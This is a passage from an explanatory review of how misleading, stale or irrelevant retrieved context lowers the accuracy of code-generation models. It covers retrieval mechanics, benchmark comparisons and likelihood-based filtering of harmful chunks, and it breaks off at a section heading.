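# Misleading retrieved context in code generation: how it lowers accuracy and whether filtering prevents it

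## How retrieval for code generation works, and how it can go wrong

A language model that writes code works from the text in its prompt, but in a real project much of the information it needs is in other files. For example, a programmer may want to call a function defined in another file, and the open file may not show which arguments it takes. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual remedy. Before the model writes, a search program looks for relevant text in a collection, such as the project's own repository, a documentation site or a store of worked examples, and adds what it finds to the prompt. *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 152 papers on the method, divides the basic system into a retriever, which selects text, and a generator, the language model that writes code from it.

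*CrossCodeEval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives a case where retrieval helps. The code model CodeGen-2B had to finish a Python test for the class `CaseConverter`. Given only the open file, it called `convert_camel_to_snake`, a method that does not exist. When its prompt included the class definition from another file, it used the correct name, `camel_to_snake`.

Retrieval can also lead a model to write worse code, because some of the retrieved text is off topic, out of date or wrong. A model that would have written the right line without that text may write a wrong line with it. Measuring how often this happens is easier than finding out whether anyone can remove the harmful text without losing the useful text.

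### One completion, step by step

Take an invented example. A programmer is writing an invoice module and has stopped at the end of the last line:

```python
from billing.format import format_price

def total_line(order):
    total = sum(item.cost for item in order.items)
    return "Due: " +
```

The right continuation is `format_price(total, order.currency)`. The helper `format_price` used to take only an amount, and a recent change gave it a second argument, the currency. The invoice file does not show this. Four pieces of code from elsewhere compete for a place in the prompt:

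```python
# current definition, billing/format.py
def format_price(amount, currency):
    return currency + " " + str(round(amount, 2))

# old definition, from a search index built before the change
def format_price(amount):
    return str(round(amount, 2))

# similarly named helper, orders/export.py
def format_prices(order):
    return [str(item.cost) for item in order.items]

# unrelated file, mail/retry.py
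def wait_seconds(attempt):
    return min(60, 2 ** attempt)
```

Before any search, the system cuts every file into chunks, short blocks that the retriever returns whole. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact-driven Context Filtering For Cross-file Code Completion*, used a window of ten lines that moves five lines at a time. A 30-line file then gives five overlapping chunks: lines 1–10, 6–15, 11–20, 16–25 and 21–30. The overlap makes it less likely that a cut separates a function's first line from the code around it. Wu, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *Repoformer*, took 20-line chunks for short completions and 50-line chunks for whole functions, and moved the window by half its length. (The invented chunks above are shorter than real ones, to keep the arithmetic small.)

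Next the system needs a query. Li and colleagues used the ten lines just before the gap. In the example, that is everything the programmer has written so far.

The retriever then scores each chunk against the query. A common score is the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words that query and chunk share, divided by the number of distinct words in either:

J(Q, C) = |Q ∩ C| / |Q ∪ C|

Counting names and keywords and ignoring numbers and punctuation, the query above has 17 distinct words. The four candidates score as follows.

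| Candidate | Words shared | Words in either | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarly named helper | 8 | 19 | 0.42 |
| Old definition | 3 | 20 | 0.15 |
| Current definition | 3 | 21 | 0.14 |
| Unrelated file | 2 | 20 | 0.10 |

The similarly named helper ranks first by a wide margin because it loops over an order's items, as the code before the gap does. The old definition scores slightly higher than the current one because it lacks the word `currency`, which the programmer needs. A retriever that returned two chunks would leave out the only one with the answer. Real systems return more (Ding and colleagues took the top five, Li and colleagues the top ten), which makes them more likely to include both the right chunk and wrong ones.

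BM25, a long-standing search-engine formula, also counts shared words but gives rare words more weight and corrects for length. Embedding methods use a neural network to turn the query and each chunk into lists of numbers and compare the lists, so two pieces of code can match without sharing words. The choice of method made little difference when Ding and colleagues compared retrievers on Python tasks with the model StarCoder. Outputs were identical to the reference code 15.7% of the time with BM25, 15.9% with the embedding model UniXcoder and 16.5% with an OpenAI embedding model.

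The system then adds the retrieved chunks to the prompt. Wu and colleagues inserted them as code comments, each under a line giving its file path. *RepoCoder* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) put the best match last, right next to the unfinished code. Wu and colleagues cut off the retrieved text after 512 tokens (the word pieces a model reads and writes), so a useless chunk can push out a useful one even if the model ignores the useless one.

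Finally, the model writes the missing code one token at a time. In left-to-right completion, the prompt includes the code before the gap but not the code after it. Infilling, or fill-in-the-middle, includes both, and the code after the gap often shows what the missing lines are for. With ten retrieved chunks in the prompt, the model StarCoderBase-3B reproduced the missing line exactly in 48.0% of Li and colleagues' left-to-right tests and 56.3% of their infilling tests, so results from the two settings are not directly comparable.

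### Why the query is weak

In question answering, a query such as "What is the capital of Germany?" specifies what the searcher wants and shares most of its words with the sentence that answers it. In code completion, the query is the code before the gap, and Li and colleagues point out that its connection to the code that belongs in the gap is often indirect. In the invoice example, the lines before the gap add up costs, while the missing code formats a price.

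*RepoBench* (Liu, Xu and McAuley, 2023) tested how well retrievers find the one snippet that the next line of code depends on, among ten or more candidates, when the query is the three preceding lines. On Python tasks where the file had not yet used the imported code, Jaccard similarity ranked the right snippet first 10.0% of the time and UniXcoder 17.7%, compared with 6.4% for random selection.

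Adding the correct answer to the query shows how much a weak query lowers accuracy, though no real tool could do this. When Ding and colleagues tried it, StarCoder's rate of exact Python completions rose from 15.7% to 21.0% through better search alone, with the same model and collection.

RepoCoder, a system by Zhang and colleagues, has the model write a draft, then searches again with the draft in the query. This approximates searching with part of the real answer, without needing access to it. In their motivating example, the model's first attempt at a function call had reasonable but wrong parameters, and searching with that attempt retrieved the correct signature. On function-call tasks with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the second round raised the share of exact completions from 47.7% to 49.2%, compared with 50.1% when the query contained part of the real answer.

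Wu and colleagues used a method from earlier work that takes less computation: when a chunk matches the query, they put the chunk that follows it into the prompt instead. If a chunk resembles the code before the gap, the next chunk may resemble the missing code. Zhang and colleagues doubted that this shift suits every chunk, and in the example it would not help retrieve the current definition.

### Irrelevant, misleading, stale and poisoned context

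The three wrong candidates in the example are wrong in different ways.

The retry file is irrelevant context, meaning it has no bearing on the correct answer. It might do harm by taking up space or by interfering with the model's output in some general way, but it doesn't lead to any particular mistake.

The helper `format_prices` is misleading context, which is text that makes a particular wrong answer more likely, in this case `format_prices(order)`. The helper works correctly and is misleading only because it looks like what the programmer wants.

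The old definition is stale context, meaning that it was correct for an earlier version of the code but is wrong for the current one. It too points to a specific mistake, `format_price(total)`, which stops the program because an argument is missing. Stale context deserves its own name because the usual relevance test cannot catch it. The text comes from the right project and file and describes the right function.

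Such changes are ordinary. In *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 17 of them from the histories of five well-known Python projects, and in 13 the helper had gained or lost a single argument. Of 28 outputs they classified in which a model had followed the old version, 22 left out a new argument, as in the invoice example.

Poisoned context is text that somebody has planted so that the model will write bad code. None of the four candidates is poisoned, though the old definition would be if an attacker had planted it in the index. Experiments with insecure retrieved code need separate treatment because an attacker intends the harm and can also tailor the text to rank highly.

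These categories describe the kind of error to expect, but not how large the effect will be. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "The capital of Germany is" and the raw score that a model gives to the word "Berlin". Putting the false statement that the capital is Munich before the prompt lowered the score by 2.6. A sentence about computers performing simulations lowered it by 2.3, although it contains no rival answer. A true sentence about the capital of France raised the score by 1.8. This is only one question, but it suggests that irrelevant text can be harmful and that text about something else can be useful.

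Research on such distraction began with question answering and arithmetic. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a distracting sentence to the passages of a reading test, and the average score of sixteen systems fell from 75% to 36%. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added irrelevant sentences of several kinds to school arithmetic problems. Of the problems a model had originally solved, it got at most 18% right every time, across all the kinds of sentence added. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, found that language models were still sensitive to irrelevant context in a synthetic arithmetic benchmark.

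### Scoring the result

Researchers measure the effect of a piece of context by running the same task with and without it and comparing the results. They use different measures, and the choice can change the conclusion.

Log-likelihood needs no finished output. It records how much probability the model gives to the correct code, by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities of its tokens, each predicted from the context C and the correct tokens before it:

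L(Y | C) = Σ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, C)

Suppose the correct answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The sum of their natural logarithms, the answer's log-likelihood, is −1.02. If the old definition enters the prompt and the last probability drops to 0.1, the sum falls to −3.22. Values nearer zero are better, and the relative change that one chunk causes is its contribution score. Log-likelihood can change even when the shift is too small to alter the output, so a worse value does not prove that the model would have written anything different.

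The remaining measures apply to code that the model has written. Exact match (EM) is 1 if the output is identical to the reference code and 0 otherwise. Edit similarity (ES) gives partial credit. It takes the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the output into the reference, divides it by the length of the longer of the two, and subtracts the result from 1. A unit test runs the code. Wu and colleagues count an output as passing if putting it in place of the original code causes no test in the repository to fail.

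Here are four possible outputs for the invoice line, with a test that checks the printed total for an order in dollars.

| Output | EM | ES | Unit test |
|---|---|---|---|
| `format_price(total, order.currency)` | 1 | 1.00 | pass |
| `format_price(total, currency=order.currency)` | 0 | 0.80 | pass |
| `format_price(total, item.currency)` | 0 | 0.89 | fail |
| `format_price(total)` | 0 | 0.54 | fail |

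Over these four outputs, EM is 25%, average ES is 0.81 and the unit-test pass rate is 50%. The output in the second row is correct, but EM counts it as a failure because it names the argument. ES is more misleading here, because it scores this working line below the one with `item.currency`, which crashes because `item` does not exist at that point in the program. If a retrieved chunk led the model to name its arguments, EM would fall even though the code still worked.

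Weng and colleagues ran into a similar problem. They checked outputs against patterns for the old and new calls, and on one task they suspected that the outputs were valid calls in a form the patterns did not cover. Running the code is a safer check, though a test can only catch the mistakes its author thought to test for.

Some studies let the model attempt each task several times and report pass@k, the share of tasks solved by at least one of k attempts. If a model makes three attempts at a task and one passes, an attempt drawn at random passes one time in three, so pass@1 for that task is 0.33. A random pair includes the passing attempt two times in three, so pass@2 is 0.67, and pass@3 is 1. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. A high pass@k can hide harm from retrieved context, because a task still counts as solved if the context makes most attempts fail but one of the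 k attempts passes.

### The benchmarks that recur

Three collections of tasks supply many of the numbers on repository-level completion.

- RepoEval, which Zhang and colleagues introduced with RepoCoder, has 1,600 single lines, 1,600 function calls and 373 function bodies to complete, from 14 Python repositories. Unit tests score the function bodies. Wu and colleagues report on 455 function tasks, so pass rates from the two papers do not line up exactly.
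- CrossCodeEval, by Ding and colleagues, has about 10,000 short completions in Python, Java, TypeScript and C#, each of which uses code defined in another file.
- CrossCodeLongEval, by Wu and colleagues, draws on 1,500 of the CrossCodeEval project's Python repositories and asks for longer pieces, either blocks of several lines or whole functions.

CrossCodeEval is well suited to measuring how much retrieval helps but less suited to measuring how much it harms, because Ding and colleagues discarded every task that a small model could complete exactly from the open file alone. Without retrieval, even the 15.5-billion-parameter StarCoder gets only 8.8% of the Python tasks exactly right, so there are few correct answers that bad context could make wrong.

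## Benchmark comparisons of the same tasks with and without retrieval

When a model attempts the same tasks with and without retrieved text, and nothing else changes, each task counts as improved, unchanged or worsened. If the tasks are scored with unit tests, a task has worsened when the model's code passes without retrieval but fails with it.

Most papers publish only the average score of each run. The difference between the two averages mixes the gains with the losses:

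change in pass rate = (improved − worsened) / number of tasks

Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks without retrieval and 50 with it. Very different outcomes fit those totals.

| Outcome | Improved | Worsened | Pass both times | Fail both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
| B | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 0 | 10 |

Retrieval raises the pass rate from 40% to 50% in all three cases. In A it does no harm, in B it breaks half of the tasks the model could already solve, and in C it breaks all of them. If bad context were removed perfectly, so that the model used retrieved text only where it helps, the pass rate would stay at 50% in A but rise to 70% in B and 90% in C.

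The counts also affect how far to trust the average. McNemar's exact test, a standard test for paired results, ignores the unchanged tasks and calculates how often chance alone would split the changed ones at least this unevenly. The probability is 0.2% for A and 20% for B, although the average gain is the same.

When tasks can receive partial scores, the size of each change matters too. *Large-scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives* (2026) compares LEGO, a system that reuses existing code, with a baseline on 522 tasks. LEGO did better on 326, equally well on 112 and worse on 84. The average gain (0.336) was almost four times the average loss (0.089), but on one task LEGO scored 0.081 and the baseline scored 0.667. The comparison covers two whole systems, so it does not isolate the effect of retrieval, but few papers on retrieval report their losses in this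 much detail.

### Improved and worsened tasks on RepoEval

Wu and colleagues ran four models on RepoEval with and without retrieval and counted the tasks whose results changed, to support their argument for a model that decides whether to retrieve. Both runs included the code before and after the gap to be filled, so they differed only in the chunks retrieved from other files.

On function-call tasks, scored by edit similarity, retrieval brought about 20% of the outputs closer to the reference code and moved almost as many further away. The other 60% or so scored the same, mostly because the model wrote identical code with and without retrieval. The averages don't show the losses. StarCoder's average edit similarity on these tasks rose from 71.0 to 74.5, and its exact matches rose from 44.5% to 51.1%.

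On 455 function bodies they used unit tests, and far fewer tasks got worse.

| Model | Solved without retrieval | Improved | Worsened | Solved with retrieval | Share of solved tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder (16B) | 158 | 53 | 16 | 195 | 10% |
| StarCoderBase-1B | 101 | 32 | 16 | 117 | 16% |
| CodeGen-Mono-16B | 108 | 25 | 23 | 110 | 21% |

(The numbers of solved tasks follow from the published pass rates. The table omits the fourth model, CodeGen-Mono-2B, because its figures conflict. Its counts imply a net gain of 19 functions, and its pass rates imply 9.)

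CodeGen-Mono-16B is a real example of outcome B. Retrieval changed the result on 48 functions, and the model failed a fifth of the functions it could write without retrieval. Its pass rate still rose by 0.4 points because it gained slightly more functions than it lost.

With retrieval, nearly 20% of function calls got worse, compared with between 3.5% and 5% of function bodies, though Wu and colleagues describe the pattern as the same for both. Part of the gap comes from the metrics. Function bodies were scored by unit tests, which can register harm only where the code passed without retrieval, and StarCoder failed 65% of those tasks without it. Function calls were scored by edit similarity, which can fall on any task, including one where the output was wrong both times or where the new code is written differently but works just as well.

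The tasks also differ. A function call is much shorter than a function body, and the function tasks come from very small repositories, which are easier to test. Scoring the same outputs both against the reference text and with tests would separate the effect of the metric from the effect of the tasks. Until then, the 20% is best read as how often retrieval moved the text away from the reference, and the 3.5–5% as how often it broke working code.

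### Random code from the same project

In 2023, Liu and colleagues filled prompts for Codex, an early OpenAI code model, with randomly chosen snippets, and accuracy did not fall. This suggests that irrelevant code is not generally harmful.

Codex wrote the next line of a file from a prompt of up to 6,400 tokens. Without retrieval, the file's own code could fill the whole prompt. In the other runs, the file's code took up about 1,600 tokens, and snippets from other files could fill the rest. The table gives the share of exact matches.

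| Text from other files | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 40.4% |
| Random snippets | 34.2% | 40.8% |
| Snippets ranked by UniXcoder, best match last | 37.1% | 41.8% |
| Only the snippet that the next line depends on | 35.8% | 41.6% |
| Random snippets, then the right one last | 36.2% | 41.5% |

Random snippets helped slightly, even though they left less room for the file's own code. Adding them alongside the correct snippet barely changed scores, which rose 0.4 points in Python and fell 0.1 in Java. Liu and colleagues suggest that more code from the repository helps the model understand the project as a whole.

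This evidence is weaker than it looks. Liu and colleagues had limited access to Codex, so they could make only one random selection, and they call the results "indicative and not conclusive". The random snippets were also drawn only from definitions that the unfinished file imports, so they were still code that the file's author had chosen to use. When the next line used nothing from other files, where imported code is least useful, the random snippets raised exact matches by 0.4 points in Python and lowered them by 0.2 in Java.

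Code from the same project therefore seems nearly harmless when it doesn't particularly resemble the answer, at least when Codex is writing single lines. Retrievers, however, are designed to find code that resembles the answer.

### Similar code alongside other context

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *What to Retrieve for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation?*, tested similar code by itself and in combination with two other kinds of context. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote whole functions from descriptions, on two benchmarks called RepoExec and CoderEval. The prompt could include any mix of three things:

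- the code above the target function in the same file;
- the APIs that the correct answer calls (here, mostly other functions in the repository);
- the five snippets in the repository most similar to the correct answer.

Gu and colleagues used the correct answer to choose the APIs and similar snippets, to test each kind of context at its best. This makes it harder to attribute any harm from similar code to a weak query like those in the previous section.

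Three kinds of context make eight combinations. The table pairs them up, with pass@1 before and after adding the similar code.

| Rest of the context | GPT-4o mini, RepoExec | GPT-4o mini, CoderEval | Gemini, RepoExec | Gemini, CoderEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.62 → 16.90 | 18.26 → 20.00 | 16.90 → 17.18 | 17.39 → 13.48 |
| Called APIs | 25.63 → 25.36 | 25.65 → 22.17 | 26.20 → 27.32 | 22.61 → 19.13 |
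| In-file context | 29.01 → 22.53 | 30.43 → 14.35 | 30.99 → 24.22 | 23.04 → 13.91 |
| In-file context and called APIs | 37.75 → 29.86 | 36.52 → 19.57 | 38.59 → 32.67 | 25.22 → 22.17 |

When the prompt included the in-file context, adding similar code lowered every score, by 3 to 17 points. The paper's abstract reports a loss of up to 15%. Without the in-file context, adding similar code had much less effect. Of those eight scores, four rose slightly, one barely changed, and three fell by 3.5 to 3.9 points.

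The largest losses more than cancelled the benefit of the other context. GPT-4o mini solved 30.43% of CoderEval tasks with the in-file context, but only 14.35% when the similar code was added, which is lower than the 18.26% it solved with no context. The gap remained with five attempts per task, when the model solved 37.83% with the in-file context, 23.04% with both, and 26.52% with no context.

Gu and colleagues argue that a repository often has no other function that does the same job as the missing one, so the nearest matches mislead the model. They expect less trouble when only a few lines are missing, since short patterns recur more often. This may be right, but it does not explain why the same snippets did so little damage on their own. Prompt length is another possible cause. In a separate analysis, they compared tasks that a model solved with the called APIs alone but failed once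 the in-file context was added with tasks it solved both times. The first group had much longer prompts. They did not test harmless filler of the same length as the similar code, so their results cannot separate the two explanations.

Real retrieval did no better than idealised retrieval. RepoCoder, which searches a second time using a draft answer, scored below plain in-file context for both models on both benchmarks. With GPT-4o mini on RepoExec, for example, it solved 19.72% of tasks, compared with 29.01% for in-file context.

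Later work supports the finding that called functions are worth retrieving. *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* (2026) added dependency context to three retrievers that look for similar code. This improved Qwen3-Coder-30B's pass@1 on CoderEval by 14.65% to 30.99%. The paper presents the two kinds of context as complementary. Based on Gu and colleagues' table, a further test would be to remove the similar code but keep the dependency context, and see whether the score rises.

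### Documentation, forum posts and worked examples

Retrieval can also bring in text from outside the project. Wang, Asai and colleagues (2024) studied this in *CodeRAG-Bench*. They compared runs without retrieval to runs with the retriever's choices, and added a third run with "gold" documents, which they had identified as right for each task. The retriever is at fault if gold documents help and retrieved ones do not, but if even gold documents do not help, the model did not need them.

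Retrieval from the local repository helped a great deal on RepoEval's function-body tasks. GPT-3.5-turbo solved 23.9% of them without retrieval and between 30.8% and 49.6% with it, depending on the retriever. StarCoder2-7B improved from 26.5% to as much as 53.9%. Some of this gain may be artificial, because a good retriever could find the answers if they were left in the searched collection. The paper describes RepoEval's gold documents as snippets of the missing functions, and it mentions removing answers from the collection only for a simpler set of exercises.

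The results were very different on DS-1000, a set of 1,000 data-science problems that use common Python libraries. Here the retrieved text was library documentation.

| Model | No documents | Gold documents | Retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 43.7% | 42.9% | 36.7–37.4% |
| DeepSeekCoder-7B | 41.4% | 43.2% | 35.5–36.6% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 29.2% | 30.0% | 33.4–36.7% |

The right documentation lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy by less than one point, while the documentation that retrievers chose lowered it by more than six, a net loss of at least 63 correct solutions on 1,000 problems. The four main retrievers often found the wrong pages, scoring between 5 and 33 on a 100-point measure of how highly they ranked the right ones. But the best of the four lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy almost as much as the worst, so wrong pages may not fully explain the drop.

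The documents that lowered the other two models' scores raised StarCoder2-7B's score, and by more than the gold documents did. So whether a document lowers accuracy depends partly on the model. Wang and colleagues suspect that strong models gain little from documents about popular libraries because they have already memorised those libraries. To check this, they selected the problems in another benchmark, ODEX, that use its 20 rarest libraries. Gold documents raised GPT-4o's score on those problems from 20.7% to 27.6%, but barely changed its score on ODEX as a whole (44.6% and 44.2%).

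Wang and colleagues also tested adding outside material to good local context. On RepoEval, GPT-4o solved 32.4% of tasks without retrieval and 62.2% with code from the local repository. They then added the top result from each of five outside sources: programming solutions, tutorials, library documentation, Stack Overflow posts and files from other GitHub projects. The score fell to 54.2%, a net loss of about 30 of the 373 functions. With the same retriever, StarCoder2-7B's score hardly changed, going from 51.2% to 50.9%. They call the mixed context comparable with local code alone, which is fair for StarCoder2-7B but understates the drop for GPT-4o.

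GPT-4o's loss resembles Gu and colleagues' result, since in both cases adding material to a useful prompt made it worse. Four of the five outside sources, each used on its own, lowered GPT-4o's score from its level without retrieval to between 27.8% and 29.0%. Only the programming solutions raised it, to 35.4%.

Retrieval has even less room to help on short, self-contained exercises. *Context-Augmented Code Generation Using Programming Knowledge Graphs* (2026) retrieved from a store of general Python questions and answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 such exercises, adding the top BM25 result lowered the average score of five open models from 49.0% to 34.8%. On MBPP, a similar set, the average fell from 45.4% to 35.2%. Searching the same store for small blocks of code raised the averages to 55.0% and 48.2%, so the size and form of the retrieved text made a large difference. One of the five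 models, DeepSeek-Coder-7B, still scored lower on both sets than it did without retrieval.

The much stronger Claude Sonnet 4 solved 96.3% of HumanEval without retrieval and between 94.5% and 95.1% with it, a difference of only two or three problems. A model that already solves nearly every problem has little to gain from retrieved code, and when that code misleads it, it fails problems it would otherwise have solved.

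In *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving*, Baggio, Lunardi and colleagues (November 2026) repeated the test of random context, using solved examples as the context. Six models each attempted 81 programming-contest problems three times. The average pass rate was 17.9% with no examples, 17.3% with random examples and 20.4% with similar ones.

The effects are small. Over all 486 attempts, the models solved three fewer problems with random examples and twelve more with similar ones than with no examples. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, solved 50 problems without examples, 48 with random ones and 52 with similar ones. Random examples hurt Claude 3.7 Sonnet most, lowering its total from 14 to 10, while GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B did slightly better with them. These results don't show the large harm from similar material that Gu and colleagues found.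 However, Baggio and colleagues kept only the problems for which their search found a sufficiently similar example, which excluded the cases where Gu and colleagues would expect the most trouble.

### Newer models

Most of these models are old by the standards of late 2026. *PolyCodeEval* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent ones on 2,324 functions in Python, Java, Go, C++ and JavaScript. It compared generation without retrieval to generation with three retrieval systems: RepoCoder, HCP (which prunes the context after retrieving it) and AlignCoder (which improves the query and uses a specially trained retriever). The table gives the share of functions that compiled and passed every test.

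| Method | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 48.8% | 40.4% | 50.7% |
| RepoCoder | 71.7% | 58.7% | 65.9% |
| HCP | 68.9% | 43.2% | 56.0% |
| AlignCoder | 50.3% | 59.4% | 36.7% |

Eight of the nine combinations scored higher than the run without retrieval, so newer models can benefit from repository context. RepoCoder, which did badly in Gu and colleagues' experiments, did best here with two of the three models.

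Different baselines explain at least some of that contrast. Gu and colleagues compared RepoCoder with a model that already had the in-file context. In PolyCodeEval, the run without retrieval had only a structured description of the function, while RepoCoder normally uses the code in the open file as well as retrieved snippets. Much of RepoCoder's 23-point gain with GPT-5.4 may therefore come from the in-file context, which was also the most useful single kind of context in Gu and colleagues' table. Because papers differ in what "without retrieval" includes, a paired comparison may measure more than the effect of retrieval.

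AlignCoder raised GPT-5.4's overall score by 1.5 points, or about 35 functions, but results varied by language. GPT-5.4 solved about 73 more functions in JavaScript and about 21 more in C++, but about 57 fewer in Python, where its pass rate fell from 42.5% to 19.8%. The share of Python code that ran without build errors rose from 71.4% to 77.4%, so the extra failures came from code that ran but gave wrong results. Misleading context could produce that pattern, though the totals aren't enough to prove it.

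The one overall loss, AlignCoder with DeepSeek-V4 Pro, seems to have a different cause. About 290 of the 325 functions lost were in JavaScript, where the share of outputs that built fell from 98.3% to 16.7%. AlignCoder's retriever was trained only on Python and Java, but a drop that large seems more likely to come from a technical fault in the prompt or in how the system inserted the code than from the model copying bad examples.

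Yang and colleagues paired results by task and applied McNemar's test. With GPT-5.4, the gains from RepoCoder and HCP were very unlikely to be due to chance. For AlignCoder, only the rise in the share of code that built was statistically significant. A significant net gain does not show how many individual functions got worse.

### What the comparison cannot show

A task's result can change between runs even when retrieval has no effect, because models usually choose their words partly at random. The same prompt can produce working code on one attempt and broken code on the next. Gu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which allows a fair amount of this variation, and Yang and colleagues used 0.2. Researchers can measure the variation by running the version without retrieval twice and counting the tasks whose results change. Without that check, the counts of improved and worsened tasks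 include some that changed only by chance.

Tasks from the same repository may also succeed or fail together, which makes a benchmark less informative than its size suggests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a paired comparison of 370 agent tasks from 46 repositories did not account for this grouping in its estimate of uncertainty.

The larger gap is that these comparisons don't isolate the cause of a change in accuracy. Retrieved text makes the prompt longer, can push out other code, changes the layout, and gives the model something to copy. The kinds of error can give a clue. In *Context-Augmented Code Generation Using Programming Knowledge Graphs*, StarCoder2-7B was tested on MBPP with and without retrieved blocks of code. Adding them reduced the number of answers that ran but gave a wrong result from 198 to 147, but increased indentation errors from 0 to 18.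 The indentation errors probably have more to do with how the code was inserted than with its content, and better formatting might prevent them without removing any context.

The comparison also does not show which chunk caused the harm. Gu and colleagues added five similar snippets at once, and Wang and colleagues did the same with five outside documents. One chunk may have caused all the harm while the other four helped, or the chunks may have been harmful only in combination. To find out, researchers would have to rerun each task with different chunks removed. Five chunks allow 32 combinations and ten allow 1,024, and each combination needs a new output and a new test run for every task.

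## Likelihood measurements of single chunks and of sets

Measuring log-likelihood can identify which chunk caused the harm with much less computation, because the model doesn't have to generate a finished output. Researchers add the correct code to the end of the prompt, and the model computes the probability of each token of that code in a single pass. Scoring ten chunks one at a time takes eleven passes per task, one without retrieved text and one for each chunk, and requires no tests.

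### The contribution score

Li and colleagues used this method to score single chunks. They measured the log-likelihood L of the correct code Y twice, first with only the in-file context C in the prompt and then with one retrieved chunk c added. Their contribution score is the relative change, which they print as:

S(c) = [L(Y | C, c) − L(Y | C)] / L(Y | C)

As printed, the formula gives the wrong sign. Probabilities are below 1, so their logarithms are negative, and so is the denominator. A chunk that makes the correct code more likely gives a positive numerator and therefore a negative score. Li and colleagues clearly intend the opposite, since they expect a chunk with critical information to raise the likelihood and they label high scores positive. The pseudocode for their labelling procedure has the same slip. The version that fits their labels divides by the absolute value:

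S(c) = [L(Y | C, c) − L(Y | C)] / |L(Y | C)|

They label a chunk positive if its score is above +10%, negative if it is below −5%, and neutral otherwise. Suppose the correct code has a log-likelihood of −20 without retrieval. Three chunks might change it as follows.

| Log-likelihood with the chunk | Change | Score | Label | New probability ÷ old probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −17 | +3 | +15% | positive | 20 |
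| −20.4 | −0.4 | −2% | neutral | 0.67 |
| −21.5 | −1.5 | −7.5% | negative | 0.22 |

The last column expresses the change in terms of probability. The neutral chunk makes the correct code a third less likely, so some chunks classed as "neutral" do a little harm.

Because the score is relative, the same label can reflect different changes in probability on easy and hard tasks. If the model already gives the correct code a probability of 90.5%, a chunk that lowers it to 89.9% is labeled negative. If the correct code is a long function with a log-likelihood of −100, a chunk can make it 100 times less likely and still be labeled neutral. In the invoice example, the old definition of `format_price` lowered the log-likelihood from −1.02 to −3.22, which gives a score of about −215%.

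### How many chunks help or harm

Li and colleagues scored the top ten chunks for each function-call task in RepoEval. Of these chunks, 15% were positive and 5.6% were negative, leaving about 79% neutral. Only about half of the tasks had any positive chunk, and most of those had just one or two. Negative chunks appeared in 19.81% of the tasks.

Of the 16,000 chunks (ten for each of 1,600 tasks), roughly 900 are negative. They occur in 317 tasks, an average of nearly three per affected task. Neighbouring chunks overlap, so one misleading passage can produce two negative chunks, which may explain some of this clustering.

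Later in the paper, Li and colleagues count 285 function-call tasks with a negative chunk instead of 317, without explaining the difference. They also count 166 such tasks among RepoEval's 1,600 single-line completions, about 10%.

They then compared results with and without retrieval on the affected tasks. The table gives exact matches on function calls, and the last row covers all the function-call tasks for comparison.

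| Model and setting | No retrieval | All ten chunks |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase-7B, infilling | 11.02% | 10.63% |
| CodeLlama-7B, infilling | 10.24% | 9.84% |
| StarCoderBase-7B, left-to-right | 3.36% | 5.46% |
| CodeLlama-7B, left-to-right | 3.36% | 6.30% |
| StarCoderBase-7B, infilling, all tasks | 40.71% | 48.16% |

Full retrieval lacks most of its usual benefit on these tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that it does worse than no retrieval, which is true for infilling, though only by 0.4 points, but not for function calls written left to right.

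These tasks are also hard. In the infilling setting, both models failed about 89% of them without any retrieved text. With so few correct completions to begin with, a negative chunk seldom turns a correct one into a wrong one. More often it lowers the likelihood of the correct answer on a task the model would have failed anyway, or cancels the benefit of another chunk.

### Removing chunks by label

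Li and colleagues checked whether the labels matter for generated code. They removed chunks by label and had StarCoderBase-3B complete the function calls again in the infilling setting.

| Retrieved chunks in the prompt | Exact match |
|---|---|
| None | 39.09% |
| All ten | 47.27% |
| All except negative | 49.96% |
| Positive only | 49.47% |
| All except neutral | 47.02% |

Removing the negative chunks raised exact matches by 2.69 points, or about 43 tasks. This further gain was about a third as large as the 8.18 points that retrieval itself had added.

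This result is unlikely to be due to chance. StarCoderBase-3B always chose the most probable next token, so identical prompts gave identical outputs, and only the roughly 317 tasks with a negative chunk could change. Li and colleagues do not report how many of those improved and how many got worse. Even if all 317 changed, with 180 improving and 137 getting worse, chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about 2% of the time. If fewer tasks changed, the evidence is stronger.

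Removing the neutral chunks barely changed accuracy, which fell by 0.25 points (four tasks) when the negative chunks were still in the prompt and by 0.49 points (eight tasks) when they were not. This agrees with the earlier experiment in which random snippets from the same project did not lower Codex's accuracy. On these short completions, filtering out neutral chunks shortens the prompt but does not make the code more accurate.

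The test uses labels that no working tool could have, because computing them requires the correct answer. It estimates how much filtering by perfect labels would improve a frozen generator, one whose weights stay the same. For StarCoderBase-3B on these tasks, the gain is a little under three points. A system that also retrains the generator can do better, and CodeFilter, which Li and colleagues trained from the same model, reached 50.59%. Better labels might also raise the figure, since these rate each chunk as if it were the only one in the prompt.

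### When chunks interact

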